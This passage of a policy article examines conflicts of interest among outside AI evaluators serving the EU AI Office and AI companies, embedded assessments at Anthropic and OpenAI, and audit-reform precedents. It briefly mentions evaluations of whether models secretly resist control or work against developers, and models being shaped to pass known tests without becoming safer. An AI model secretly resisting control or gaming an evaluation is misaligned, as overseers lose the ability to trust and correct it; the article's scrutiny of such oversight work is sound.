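METR describes its Commission contract as technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, so the contract almost certainly belongs to lot 3. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It needs these companies' permission to study their unreleased models. An evaluator in this position might hesitate to recommend to the AI Office a test or threshold that would anger the companies.

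METR tries to prevent this. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. If it cannot remove a conflict of interest, it discloses it in its report. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. An evaluator that runs long experiments could find these expensive to replace.

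Refusing payment also makes hiring harder. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for the people it needs. Donors have to cover the cost of competing.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside. According to Gyges, METR also has too few staff for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

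This last objection is weaker when METR works for the AI Office, because the Commission can compel access. The social ties are the same whoever the client is. Still, METR has published findings that are awkward for Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was using AI to develop new models much faster, and the report led to calls for regulation.

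### A consultancy that sells AI companies' products

Accenture has worked on more sides of this market than any other company in the tenders described so far. Its subsidiary Intellera supported the drafting of the Code of Practice. It also owns Faculty, which did safety research for the British government in 2023. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that Faculty would lead a team that tests Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

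A consultancy like this has two reasons to be lenient with AI companies. It may lose business if a model it recommends to clients turns out to be dangerous, and it may want to remain a preferred partner of the model's developer. Wavestone could face the same problem in lot 2 of the safety tender if the AI Office asked it to help test a Microsoft model.

Consultancies can reply that they are too large to depend on one AI company and can give the work to a separate team. They also know how businesses use AI, which is one reason Anthropic gives for choosing Accenture. A small non-profit with one big company client may well be under more pressure than a consultancy with thousands of clients. But separate teams did not satisfy critics of the BlackRock contract, which went to the company's advisory arm rather than its fund managers. The Commission would need to know how much the consultancy's other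 teams earn from the companies it tests.

### A non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules

Suppose a non-profit has called for a ban on models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and then wins a contract to set the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. If it sets the threshold low, more models will cross it and its campaign will look justified. The legal definition of a conflict of interest covers professional activities of every kind, so campaigning could count as one even though nobody pays the non-profit to reach a particular result. A company facing a fine would raise this in court.

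The non-profit can answer that its opinions are public, so the Commission can take them into account, whereas a consultancy's client list may be secret. Also, nearly everyone who understands these risks has expressed some opinion on how to regulate them. If the Commission rejected every bidder with a published opinion, it would lose most AI safety organisations and many academics.

Some organisations have rules for this. One is Apollo Research, whose head, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the US Senate about AI systems that work against their developers' intentions. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to basing its policy proposals on its scientific evidence and refusing work that would misrepresent its results. Outsiders cannot easily check such promises. The Commission could protect itself better through the design of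 the work, for example by setting the threshold before anyone tests a model and asking a second team to repeat the most important tests.

### When AI companies pay for the tests

AI companies also buy evaluations. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice sets out when they should bring in independent outside evaluators. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which predates the Code, but the Code gives companies that signed it another reason to pay for such testing.

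This market could soon be much larger than the public one. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, more than 50 times the yearly value of the AI Office's safety tender, although not all of it will be fees for evaluators.

An organisation can therefore help to build the regulator's tests and later work for a company that has to pass them. Its staff could cause a problem without leaking anything. If they know that the AI Office tests whether a model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure, they may focus on that ability when they advise the company. The company then restricts that ability, and the model passes the test without being much safer overall. Working for the company first is also awkward, because an evaluator that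 has told a company its model is safe would have to contradict itself if it found a danger while testing the same model for the Commission.

SecureBio could face either problem, since it works for both the Commission and Anthropic. It could use different staff for the two clients, but only if it has enough biologists with the right experience. It is unclear whether Anthropic pays SecureBio or what safeguards they have agreed.

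Evaluators also disagree about whether to accept companies' money. Apollo Research generally charges clients the market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. The fee cannot depend on the result. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company cannot help evaluate it.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
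|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Refuses it | Asks for the market price |
| Gifts from AI companies | Accepts free tokens but no donations | Refuses grants and investments from those it evaluates |
| Who covers the cost of an evaluation | Mostly donors | The client |
| Main risk | Losing access to models | Losing access and future fees |

METR's policy protects independence better, but donors then pay for tests that benefit some of the richest companies in the world. Apollo's policy spares donors that expense. A fixed fee removes the incentive to reach a particular result in the current evaluation, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again, and that hope will be hard to remove as long as the company chooses its own evaluator.

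*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called pooled or government funding a better arrangement than paying Accenture directly. With pooled funding, several companies would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators. Government contracts already work roughly this way, except that taxpayers provide the money.

### How the AI Office wants to judge independence

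The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It selected 20 organisations to discuss its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and experts from 19 of them attended. The results appeared in October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The AI Office concluded that evaluators should understand the risk in question and the methods for testing it, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The participants mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office replied to their concerns in its report, but described its conclusions as current views that may change as the field develops, so they are not yet fixed requirements.

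How financial independence is scored could determine who can work in this market. If any payment from a provider counted as financial influence, Apollo would fail and only evaluators with donors or government customers would qualify. A limit on the share of income from providers would be more practical. If an organisation receives €300,000 from one AI company and €300,000 from donors, the company provides 50 per cent of its income. A €150,000 contract from the AI Office would lower this to 40 per cent. Government contracts might then help an evaluator qualify for company work.

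### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in September that every leading AI company give such evaluators "employee-like access". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made a similar promise.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given this access to a team from METR. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the team's six members (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

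On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has its own agreement, with stricter terms than Anthropic's.

| Company | Assessor | Work | Payment by the company | Known terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | No | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
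| Anthropic | Accenture | Tests of models and safeguards | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI | METR | Behaviour of a model in training, and probably monitoring | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly resist control | Unclear | Two reports; redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No, except computing and equipment | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
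| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of how models work internally | Unclear | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. The staff get six weeks of access from early December. Transluce controls what it writes in its report and can publicly explain which requests OpenAI refused and how redactions affected its conclusions. An OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety will receive the complete report. But Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones.

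Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the pilot's terms on publication. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

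Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He also wrote that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism to NPR, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself states that its access is not "employee-like".

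Redactions matter more here than in ordinary scientific work because outsiders have little other evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If the evidence stays secret, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is harder when the evaluator has a conflict of interest.

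The AI Office plans an online workshop on these arrangements for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, and when a company may delay or redact their reports. It also asks whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, and how to take account of confidential work when judging their experience. The last question matters to the AI Office's own contractors, who may have little work they can show publicly after three years under confidentiality.

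The AI Office particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon. It needs their experience, but they also have an interest in rules that suit them. GovAI, a subcontractor in lot 1, wrote one of the two proposals that the Commission cites as examples of the approach. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and rotation, two safeguards that financial auditors have used for years.

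### What happened in financial audit

Companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the American energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years. A committee of board members independent of management now hires the auditor and sets its pay, and a public body inspects the auditors' work.

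The EU adopted its own limits on consulting and also required companies to change audit firms periodically. These rules removed some obvious conflicts but did not guarantee good audits. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard, whose accounts EY had approved for years, admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

A ban on AI evaluators selling other services to the same client would affect Accenture far more than METR. METR might have more trouble with rules on personal relationships, as Gyges argues. Other parts of the auditing system would be difficult to copy for now. Auditors compare accounts with agreed standards, and the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has noted that auditors in the financial sector can be liable for false assurance. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable standards, so a court would struggle to decide whether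 an evaluator had been careless.

Rotation would also be hard with so few qualified evaluators. A cooling-off period is more realistic. For instance, anyone who wrote private tests for the AI Office might have to wait a year before working for a company that has to take them. If the rule applied to individual staff, a large organisation could easily comply, but an organisation with two biologists might have to give up one client. The AI Office's contracts are small, so an evaluator that could earn more from AI companies might choose to work for the companies instead. The Commission would probably have to pay more for contractors who work only for the regulator.
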